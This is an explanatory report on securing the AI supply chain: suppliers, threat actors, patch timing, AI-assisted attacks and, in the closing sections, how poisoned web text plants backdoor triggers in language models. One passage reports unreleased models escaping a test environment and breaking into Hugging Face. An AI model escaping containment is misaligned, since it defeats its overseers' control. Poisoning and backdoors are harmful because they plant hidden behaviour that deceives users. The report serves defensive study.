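# Securing AI models and their supply chains against fast-changing cyber-attacks

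## What the AI supply chain consists of and who attacks it

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using example data. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. Hardly any organisation builds and runs a model entirely alone. Different firms collect the data, label it, make the chips, rent out the computers and write the software, and the company that offers the model to users may have had no part in training it. The AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, hardware, services and people that go into building and running an AI system. Its security matters because an attacker who cannot break into a well-defended organisation can often break into one of its suppliers.

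The AI supply chain includes thousands of organisations, but a small share of companies account for most of its recorded business ties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, including investors and government customers. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, counts only producers and finds 1,246 firms in 32 economies. In the data from Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, the best-connected tenth of companies account for 80% of the recorded ties between companies, and for more than 85% of those involving chips and computing power. These percentages are based on publicly reported deals, not revenue, and the search started from 36 large model providers, so they probably overstate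 the importance of the best-known companies. Even so, a break-in at one of the best-connected companies could affect many others.

### From raw data to a user's screen

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. Data collectors first copy web pages in bulk, buy collections from vendors or draw on a company's internal records. Any of these sources can change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that such a change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the collecting software records the state of the source at the time. Annotators, often at outside firms, then label examples or rank possible answers by quality. A single annotation firm can handle data for several competing developers. Scale AI, one of the largest, has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according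 to the company relationships that Cen and colleagues collected.

A developer is an organisation that trains or modifies a model. Only a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, train large base models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. They need specialised processors. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design these processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Many developers rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

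The developer of a base model can keep the weights and sell access through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, usually from a model hub. The leading hub, Hugging Face, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from. Other developers download these models and fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset) or quantise them (store the weights at lower precision so that the models run on cheaper machines). By the time the bank's contractor picks a model, two or three organisations may already have altered it.

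Every step so far also relies on dependencies, which are software by others that a program needs to run. Developers install most dependencies from package registries, public services such as PyPI and npm. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects that together cover the path from data collection to a running service. The projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Those packages need others in turn, which brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. An organisation takes in nearly four lines it did not choose for every line it deliberately picks. Much of this code reaches users through release pipelines, the automated systems that build software and publish new versions. A release pipeline holds credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that grant access to registries, model hubs and live services, so one compromised pipeline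 can affect several stages at once.

The last link before the customer is the operator, the organisation that runs the model or builds a service on it, which in this example is the bank or a firm it hires. The operator writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to documents that it searches for each question, gives it tools such as access to account records, and adds filters that block unwanted answers. All of these, along with the weights, affect what the customer sees. Customers' questions and ratings may then go back to the developer as new training data.

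Operators who rent a model through an API have the least visibility of its supply chain. The provider can replace the model without telling them. For example, in 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% on one test within three months, and users could not return to the earlier version. Limited visibility seems to be common. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of participants in their workshop said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The percentage is a rough indication because the survey behind the workshop covered only 18 people from 13 organisations.

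### The six components in the allied guidance

Several governments have agreed on a common division of the chain into six components. It appears in guidance on AI supply chain risks that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published on 16 October 2025 and last updated on 5 March 2026. Seven foreign agencies co-signed the guidance: the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, South Korea's National Intelligence Service, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the US National Security Agency.

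| Component | Typical suppliers | Main risks in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web crawlers, data vendors, annotation firms | Planted or poor-quality data; leaks of training data through the finished model |
| Models | Base-model developers, model hubs | Malicious code in saved model files; altered weights; hidden triggers |
| Software | Authors of frameworks and libraries, package registries | Flaws in widely used libraries; malicious packages with misleading names |
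| Infrastructure | Cloud providers, data centres | Mostly those of any computer network, plus new protocols for traffic between machines |
| Hardware | Chip designers and manufacturers | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI processors |
| Third-party services | Hosting firms, companies that manage whole AI systems | Weaknesses from the provider's own suppliers; systems shared with other customers; unclear responsibility |

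Other bodies divide the supply chain differently. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry document, uses four headings: data, model, application and infrastructure. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre use five layers, from hardware up to the user interface. They also list "grey zones" where nobody clearly has control, such as outsourced annotation and staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. This list fills a gap in the allied guidance, which does not include people among its six components. That guidance is also only advisory, so each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

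### What attackers want, and who they are

Some attackers want a model's weights, which would let them run the model without paying to train it. Attackers also try to sell developers' source code. In May 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP offered almost 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000, as CNews reported in *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). Mistral confirmed the break-in but said the stolen code did not come from its core repositories.

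Other attackers leave the model in place and corrupt its behaviour, either through data poisoning (planting training data to change how a model behaves) or by altering the weights directly. Often the goal is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning training data, though it names no victims.

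Many intruders have little interest in the model and want the computers that run it, which hold valuable credentials and expensive processors. In 2024, users who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers. Other attackers compromise a supplier to reach its customers, for example through a tampered update. *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that criminals are doing this more often because a shared dependency multiplies the effect of a single attack.

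One campaign can combine several of these aims. The attackers who took Mistral's code got in through a compromised package from an unrelated project, and they also tampered with packages that Mistral published. Distinguishing the aims is still useful because a defence against one may do nothing against another, as when a developer protects its weights from theft but releases a poisoned model.

Criminals mostly want money. TeamPCP stole cloud keys and access tokens from the systems companies use to build software, then profited from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its analysts found that attackers were targeting the libraries and connectors around the most advanced models and had not broken the models' core security. Google sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in that assessment,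 but the incidents it describes are consistent with it.

States mainly seek intelligence and lasting access. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers attacks on EU institutions and their surroundings, espionage and prepositioning (gaining access now for use later) made up 38% of recorded activity. China-linked groups accounted for the largest share of attributed activity, and supply-chain compromises were among their main methods. The report covers computer systems in general, and there is less evidence about AI specifically. As of February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) recorded no direct attacks on frontier models by the persistent, usually state-backed groups it tracks.

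The same Google report did record frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models. The companies used distillation, which involves training one model on another's outputs and requires no break-in. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

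The Coalition for Secure AI gives only a hypothetical example of an insider attack, in which an employee exploits badly set permissions on a storage system to alter a model's weights, and every application that later uses the model inherits the change. RAND, a US research organisation, sorts attackers by capability instead of motive. Neither scheme has an obvious category for the July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This was one of the most widely reported events in Cen and colleagues' data.

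### How a model differs from ordinary software

Much of what engineers have learned over decades of protecting ordinary software also applies to the packages and pipelines around a model, but it applies less well to the model itself.

Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its files. An expert can inspect the instructions in an ordinary program, but what a model learns in training is spread across all its weights, and no single number stands for a particular rule. An outsider also cannot check a model by retraining it and comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. This check works for ordinary software if the build process is designed to give identical results, because a mismatch between the published program and one rebuilt from its source code then exposes tampering. In training, however, processors work in parallel and do not always add numbers in the same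 order. Because computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum. These differences grow over millions of steps, so two honest runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A hash can confirm that a model file is the one its developer published, but not how the developer made it. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that an attacker who controls the training computers can plant a backdoor and still issue a valid provenance record, a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built.

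The security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that uses small numerical differences to activate only on specific hardware, as The Hacker News reports in *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). A buyer who tests such a model on a different kind of chip could find nothing wrong.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes over another model's weights before further training or other changes. One base model from IBM has 146 such descendants on Hugging Face, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A model may also have several parents. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for instance, descends from both a Google model and one from the Chinese Qwen family, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026). Developers can merge models by mathematically combining the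 weights of two or more, without new training. Merging blends the parents' weights together, whereas an ordinary program's dependencies usually remain separate packages that a tool can list and replace.

*modelDNA* cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. The effect of these missing records became clear in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several image generators. The researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to all the models that descended from it.

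Finally, data can change what a model does. An attacker who wants to change how an ordinary program behaves usually has to alter its code or find a flaw in it. With a model, it can be enough to publish text on a web page that a crawler later collects, because training on that text changes the weights. Data can also affect a model's behavior after training. Language models take in instructions and reference material as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. The bank's assistant consults its document store for every answer, and staff may update that store daily without changing the model. An attacker who can edit one of those documents can influence what customers read without altering the weights or code the bank approved.

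## Why attacks can outpace defences

Software companies regularly release fixes for flaws in their products, but a fix protects an organisation only after it is installed, which often takes weeks. Attackers who know of the flaw can use it until then. Defenders also depend on many suppliers, and an attacker may need to compromise only one.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on a system that nobody has repaired. Its length is the date on which the organisation installs the fix minus the date on which attackers first exploited the flaw. A related measure, time to exploit, runs from the release of the fix to the first known exploitation, and it is negative if the exploitation came first. If repair time means the number of days between the release of a fix and its installation, then:

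exposure window = repair time − time to exploit

*The find-fix asymmetry*, a blog post by xm4ch1ne (2026), cites a mean repair time of 54.81 days for 2025 from the security-testing company Edgescan. Suppose attackers start using a flaw seven days before the supplier releases a fix, and an organisation installs the fix 55 days after its release. The exposure window is 7 + 55 = 62 days. Even installing the fix on the day of its release would leave a window of seven days.

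This rough illustration assumes that Edgescan counts from the release of the fix, but a testing company may instead count from when it finds the flaw on a customer's system. The newsletter Analytics Drift cites a longer Edgescan average of 74 days for high-severity flaws, which would give a window of 81 days. Even while the window is open, attackers may never target a particular organisation.

Sometimes most of the damage from a software flaw happens before a fix exists. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, describe a criminal campaign against customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for running a company's internal operations. The criminals were exploiting it by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a fix for customers to install, and the analysts found suspicious activity from as early as 10 July. In late September the criminals emailed executives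 at numerous organisations, saying they had stolen the organisations' data.

### What Mandiant's average measures

The seven days in the example are an estimate from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Mandiant defines time to exploit as the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw before or after the release of a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The figures for the years in between come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Duo's article gives the 63 days for 2018 and 2019 together. The last column of the table below assumes a repair time of 55 days throughout, so it changes only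 with the attackers' timing.

| Period | Mean time to exploit | Exposure window with a 55-day repair time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | None (8 days to spare) |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 11 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 23 days |
| 2023 | 5 days | 50 days |
| 2024 | −1 day | 56 days |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | 62 days |

Organisations with average habits were already exposed in 2018, according to Mandiant's own study of the period, although the table seems to show that they were safe then and are exposed for two months now. That study, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), examined 60 flaws from the start of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. Attackers exploited 58% of them before a fix was available and another 27% within a month of the fix. Anyone who took 55 days to install fixes was therefore too late for at least 85% of these flaws.

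A few very late cases probably raised the early mean. Metrick and colleagues mention flaws dating from 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2019. In a sample of 60, one delay of nine years adds about 55 days to the mean, if the calculation includes it. Later samples could not contain such cases. The 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant counted for 2023 had all become public that year (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). Some of the fall from 63 days may therefore reflect a change in which flaws Mandiant counted.

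These samples also leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit ten of them, on average seven days before the fix. The mean time to exploit is −7 days, but it excludes the other 990 flaws. An administrator therefore cannot use it to estimate how long a typical flaw will go unexploited, and an organisation that treated every new flaw as already under attack would waste much of its effort.

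Installing fixes promptly can still prevent attacks when the mean time from a fix's release to the first attack is negative. Of the 138 flaws from 2023, 97 were zero-days, which attackers exploited before a fix existed. The other 41 were first exploited after the fix, most often within a month and nearly always within six months, so an organisation that installed those fixes within days would have avoided many of the attacks. Even with a zero-day, more attackers often follow later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before it was fixed in July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards.

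The dates are uncertain because victims often do not disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. CPO Magazine notes that Mandiant regards its figures as conservative for this reason. If attacks began earlier than recorded, the exposure windows would be longer.

Charrier and colleagues tracked 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, all within the range of the previous four years. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly published severe flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. The datasets differ, but they suggest that attackers are exploiting many more new flaws without a matching rise in zero-days. If so, faster repair could help more than the mean of −7 days implies.

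Time to exploit also does not cover attacks that need no software flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations, reports that exploits were the most common way in during 2025 but began only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated. Most of the others began in other ways, such as phone calls that tricked staff, access that other criminals had already gained, and email phishing.

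### How risk grows with the number of suppliers

An operator of an AI system is exposed to break-ins at all of its suppliers. Suppose it has N suppliers, that each has the same probability p of a compromise in a given year, and that the compromises are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. A particular supplier escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one compromise is therefore:

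1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 200 suppliers has a 1% yearly risk of compromise (p = 1%, N = 200), the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 87%. The chance passes 50% at 69 suppliers. Lowering it to 10% with 200 suppliers would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,900 at each. Halving either the number of suppliers or the risk at each one lowers the 87% to about 63%, so dropping suppliers that an organisation does not need can help as much as making all of them twice as safe.

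These figures are illustrative, because the 1% is an assumption, real suppliers differ widely, and a compromise at a supplier does not always reach its customers. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly small risks add up. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of AI projects, which pulled in 11,508 packages. If each package had a yearly risk of 0.01%, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would still be about 68%.

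The least realistic assumption is that suppliers are compromised independently, since one maintainer may control dozens of packages and many suppliers rent from the same cloud provider. When the risks are correlated, compromises happen less often but affect more suppliers at once. In the extreme case, where all 200 suppliers depend entirely on one component with a 1% annual risk, the chance of any compromise in a year falls from 87% to 1%, but a compromise affects all 200. The expected number of compromised suppliers is two a year in both cases.

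In a more realistic mixed case, the shared component has a 0.5% yearly risk of a failure that compromises every supplier, and each supplier has a separate 0.5% risk of its own. Each supplier's total risk is still about 1%, and the chance of at least one compromise is about 63%. The chance of losing every supplier at once is now 1 in 200 each year, whereas it was practically zero when the risks were independent. An operator that keeps a second supplier as a backup gains little if both rely on the same component.

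Criminals already exploit such links. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers who broke into providers of online business software, stole keys and access tokens, and used them to enter the systems of the providers' customers. Charrier and colleagues describe a slower version, in which spies linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Source code can help an attacker find new flaws in a product, and each flaw could affect all of the company's customers.

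### The evidence that AI speeds attackers up

To use a new flaw, an attacker has to find it and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. AI could shorten either step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) treats the two steps separately in its review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

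The evidence is clearest for building exploits. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is harder to tell how much better the model is at finding flaws. High-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, and older models might also have found many of these flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low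 severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages at finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save human time.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks much faster than a human, but the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended ones, the journalist Tom Quinn reports. Benchmarks do not show how well such a model would do against an organisation that is watching for attacks.

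Restricting a strong model gives defenders only limited time. The institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and found that it trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it.

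By autumn 2026 there was also evidence from real attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs that let an AI model carry out a break-in largely by itself. Security teams developed these programs to test their own defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with closed models that they access through illegal resellers. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed, but the NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities.

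The tools typically look for systems that anyone can reach over the internet, try lists of weak passwords and abuse poorly protected connections between programs, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which retells a TechCrunch article. The NCSC said that most of the attacks it was seeing did not even rely on known flaws that victims had failed to fix. A weak password's exposure window opens on the day someone sets it and may last for years. AI makes an attacker more likely to find the password in that time, and installing software fixes faster does not prevent this.

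According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. This roughly eightfold increase in the daily rate is too large to be ordinary variation, but AI's role in it is less certain. In many of the cases, investigators suspect that AI was used but have not confirmed it, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of customers to file reports.

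The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning shows that investigators consider the problem serious, but it gives no rate of attacks to compare with earlier years.

The main evidence against this view comes from Mandiant's investigations. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Attackers did use AI, but Mandiant saw it as an aid to methods that already worked. One program, for example, stole credentials by running prompts in AI tools it found on the victim's computer.

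Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and pass the access to a second group, which may then demand a ransom. In Mandiant's data, the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the change to closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of its 2025 investigations. Other attackers became slower and quieter. The median time an intruder spent in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean IT workers employed under false identities.

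Mandiant's figures stop at the end of 2025, before Mythos Preview and the rise that the NCSC reported, so they cannot show what AI did in 2026. But the NCSC's findings for 2026 support Mandiant's point about ordinary failures. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in the NCSC's judgement, good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the agency had seen. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services.

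Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent. There is much less evidence that it has let attackers defeat well-protected organisations. That may change, and the NCSC seems to expect it to. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published in December, warns that progress in frontier models alters the risk for every organisation.

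### Reacting faster or removing the need to react

Kutscher advises organisations to move at the speed of the attacker. This is sound advice for defences that work by reacting, because a person or program has to notice the attack, decide what to do and act in less time than the attacker needs to do damage. Installing fixes and responding to alarms are both reactive defences. So are many of the filters that screen a model's inputs, and attackers can study these filters and adapt to them.

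No analyst can read an alert and cut off a computer within 22 seconds, so the response has to be automatic or come at a different point. When attackers exploit a zero-day, defenders at first have no fix to install. Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an organisation that does so will be among the first to install one that an attacker has tampered with, as happened with the AI library LiteLLM.

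Other defences do not depend on speed. If a program cannot be reached from the internet, an attacker who scans the internet in minutes has no advantage over one who takes weeks. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* describes NCSC guidance that partly follows this approach. The NCSC recommends exposing fewer systems (particularly administrators' login pages and old equipment), keeping several layers of protection, and assuming an intruder has already got in. It also asks organisations to know which dependencies and cloud services they use. Mandiant recommends access tokens that expire quickly, so that stolen ones soon become useless, and backups that nobody can alter.

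A barrier of this kind can greatly reduce the risk in the supplier calculation. Suppose an operator separates its systems so well that only one supplier compromise in ten reaches anything valuable. The yearly risk of a harmful compromise through each supplier falls from 1% to 0.1%, and with 200 suppliers the chance of at least one in a year falls from 87% to about 18%. This reduction doesn't require the operator to detect compromises any sooner, but it does require the barriers to hold.

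Some evidence from practice suggests that safer design works. Web browsers were a favourite target for zero-days in 2021 and 2022, but accounted for less than 10% of them in 2025. Charrier and colleagues see this as a sign that browser makers' protections are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which may account for part of the fall. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google also credited safer development practices for a fall in zero-days in 2024, but noted a slow rise over the longer term.

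Attackers also respond to better design, mostly by moving to other targets. Modern browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to keep malicious code away from the rest of the computer. The sandbox escapes that Google's analysts examined from 2025 used flaws in the operating system or hardware beneath the sandbox, rather than a general method of defeating it. Meanwhile, the share of zero-days in business software and equipment reached a record 48%. Redesigning one product to be safer therefore protects its users against a class of attack, but may increase attacks on less protected products.

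The claim that security must advance faster than attacks holds for repairing weaknesses and responding to alarms. But it is a poor guide to spending if it draws money away from changes that would make speed less important, especially since most recorded attacks used weaknesses that organisations could have removed years earlier.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain from AI

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so AI need not favour either side permanently. In a July working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time.

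Rescorla's argument depends on the delay between finding a flaw and repairing every system that has it. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, whereas a defender has to write a fix, test it, publish it and wait for users to install it. Attackers and defenders with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws. Maintainers of open-source software have begun to receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI tools, which suggests that such searches already overlap. Safeguards in commercial models offer little protection, since attackers can turn to open-weight models that have none. Much of the world's software has also never been thoroughly examined by people or AI.

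Holley, writing for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argues that defences could eventually catch up, because a program has a finite number of flaws and AI tools could find and remove them all. The AI model Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox. Rescorla accepts that AI tools may eventually remove every flaw but does not consider Firefox typical, because Mozilla had access to Mythos before attackers did.

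The curl result gives Holley's argument some support. If the supply of flaws were practically endless, a much stronger model should have found many more in code that other tools had already searched, but Mythos Preview found only one. However, curl is among the most carefully audited programs, and the result could also mean that Mythos Preview is not much better than its predecessors at finding this kind of flaw.

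Even if a program has a finite number of flaws, defenders may never remove them all, because developers keep writing new code. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each round of scanning removes a tenth of those that remain. After ten rounds, about 350 are left. But if developers add 50 new flaws between rounds, the number levels off at around 500. Defenders gain in the long run only if AI finds flaws faster than developers add them. AI tools that write code could help or hurt defenders, depending on how good the code is.

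Some of the delay that worries Rescorla could help defenders. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and organisations take about 55 days to install a fix, defenders could in principle find and repair the flaws that today's strongest model can detect before everyone can download an equally capable one. Maintainers would need early access to the closed model and enough staff to write the fixes, though AI-assisted repair may help. Illegal resale of access to closed models shortens this head start.

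Rescorla sees more promise in rewriting old programs than in hunting for their flaws one at a time. Languages such as C and C++ allow mistakes in handling memory that attackers can exploit. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them. About 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025 involved memory errors, so the possible gain is large. Cost has been the main obstacle to rewriting programs, but AI is lowering it. Engineers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust in less than two weeks.

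People cannot carefully review all the new code in a large rewrite, so the rewrite could replace known kinds of error with unfamiliar ones. Mathematical proofs that code behaves as intended, and reviews by other AI tools, may reduce this risk, but Rescorla considers the security of large rewrites an open question. For the near term, the draft prioritises critical systems, such as hospitals and power supply, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. Many of these open-source projects have very little money for security, and AI developers depend on some of them.

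Holley's argument, even if right about ordinary software, does not carry over to AI models. Changing particular lines of code cannot remove a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, and Rescorla notes that nobody yet knows how to eliminate it. An operator has to assume that the model will sometimes misbehave, and has to limit the harm it can do.

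## Poisoned training data

Large language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Most of the text for this stage comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish without breaking into anything. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller datasets, often from outside annotation firms, where a dishonest worker could plant poisoned examples. Some datasets can also run code when loaded, but this attacks the computer rather than what the model learns. Nearly all the detailed evidence on data poisoning comes from experiments.

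### How planted text reaches a training set

Most text that an attacker plants on the web never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that a comment planted under a web article would reach a model. One person with automated tools can post such comments on many sites. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with planted ones, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

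A planted comment has to pass three hurdles. The page must accept comments, and the researchers found comments on only 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. The comment must also survive text extraction, in which software strips out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% did. Finally, the whole page must pass the filters. Simple rules about length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality kept 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

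3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Although 0.13% is a small share of Common Crawl, it is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to place 250 documents. Trying only pages that show comments would cut this to several thousand, although some of those sites require a login or block automated posting. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and large developers may use stricter ones.

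Advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning training data because their content loads separately and does not appear in the extracted text. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could insert poisoned data by editing Wikipedia or buying expired web addresses that a published dataset still lists.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

In pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the next token (a word or part of a word) in each training text. Suppose a few hundred documents contain an odd string of characters followed by nonsense. Adjusting the weights to make nonsense likely only after that string improves the model's predictions on the poisoned documents and has almost no effect on its other predictions. If the adjustments made nonsense more likely everywhere, predictions on billions of ordinary passages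 would get worse, and further training would correct the weights. Training therefore tends to turn the string into a trigger for nonsense.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, traces such a link inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A fixed string made these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers split the models' internal activity into simpler components, called features, and found separate ones for recognising the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the new language. Switching off some of these features suppressed the behaviour, but the features that recognised the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A defender who finds where a model detects a trigger may therefore be unable to disable the backdoor.

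Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. Guessing it is impractical without further clues, because a three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of a trillion sequences. A backdoor also has little visible effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, and clean models of the same size averaged 58.3%.

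### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models relatively safe, because even a small percentage of their training data is a huge amount of text.

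The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

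The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded by then. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

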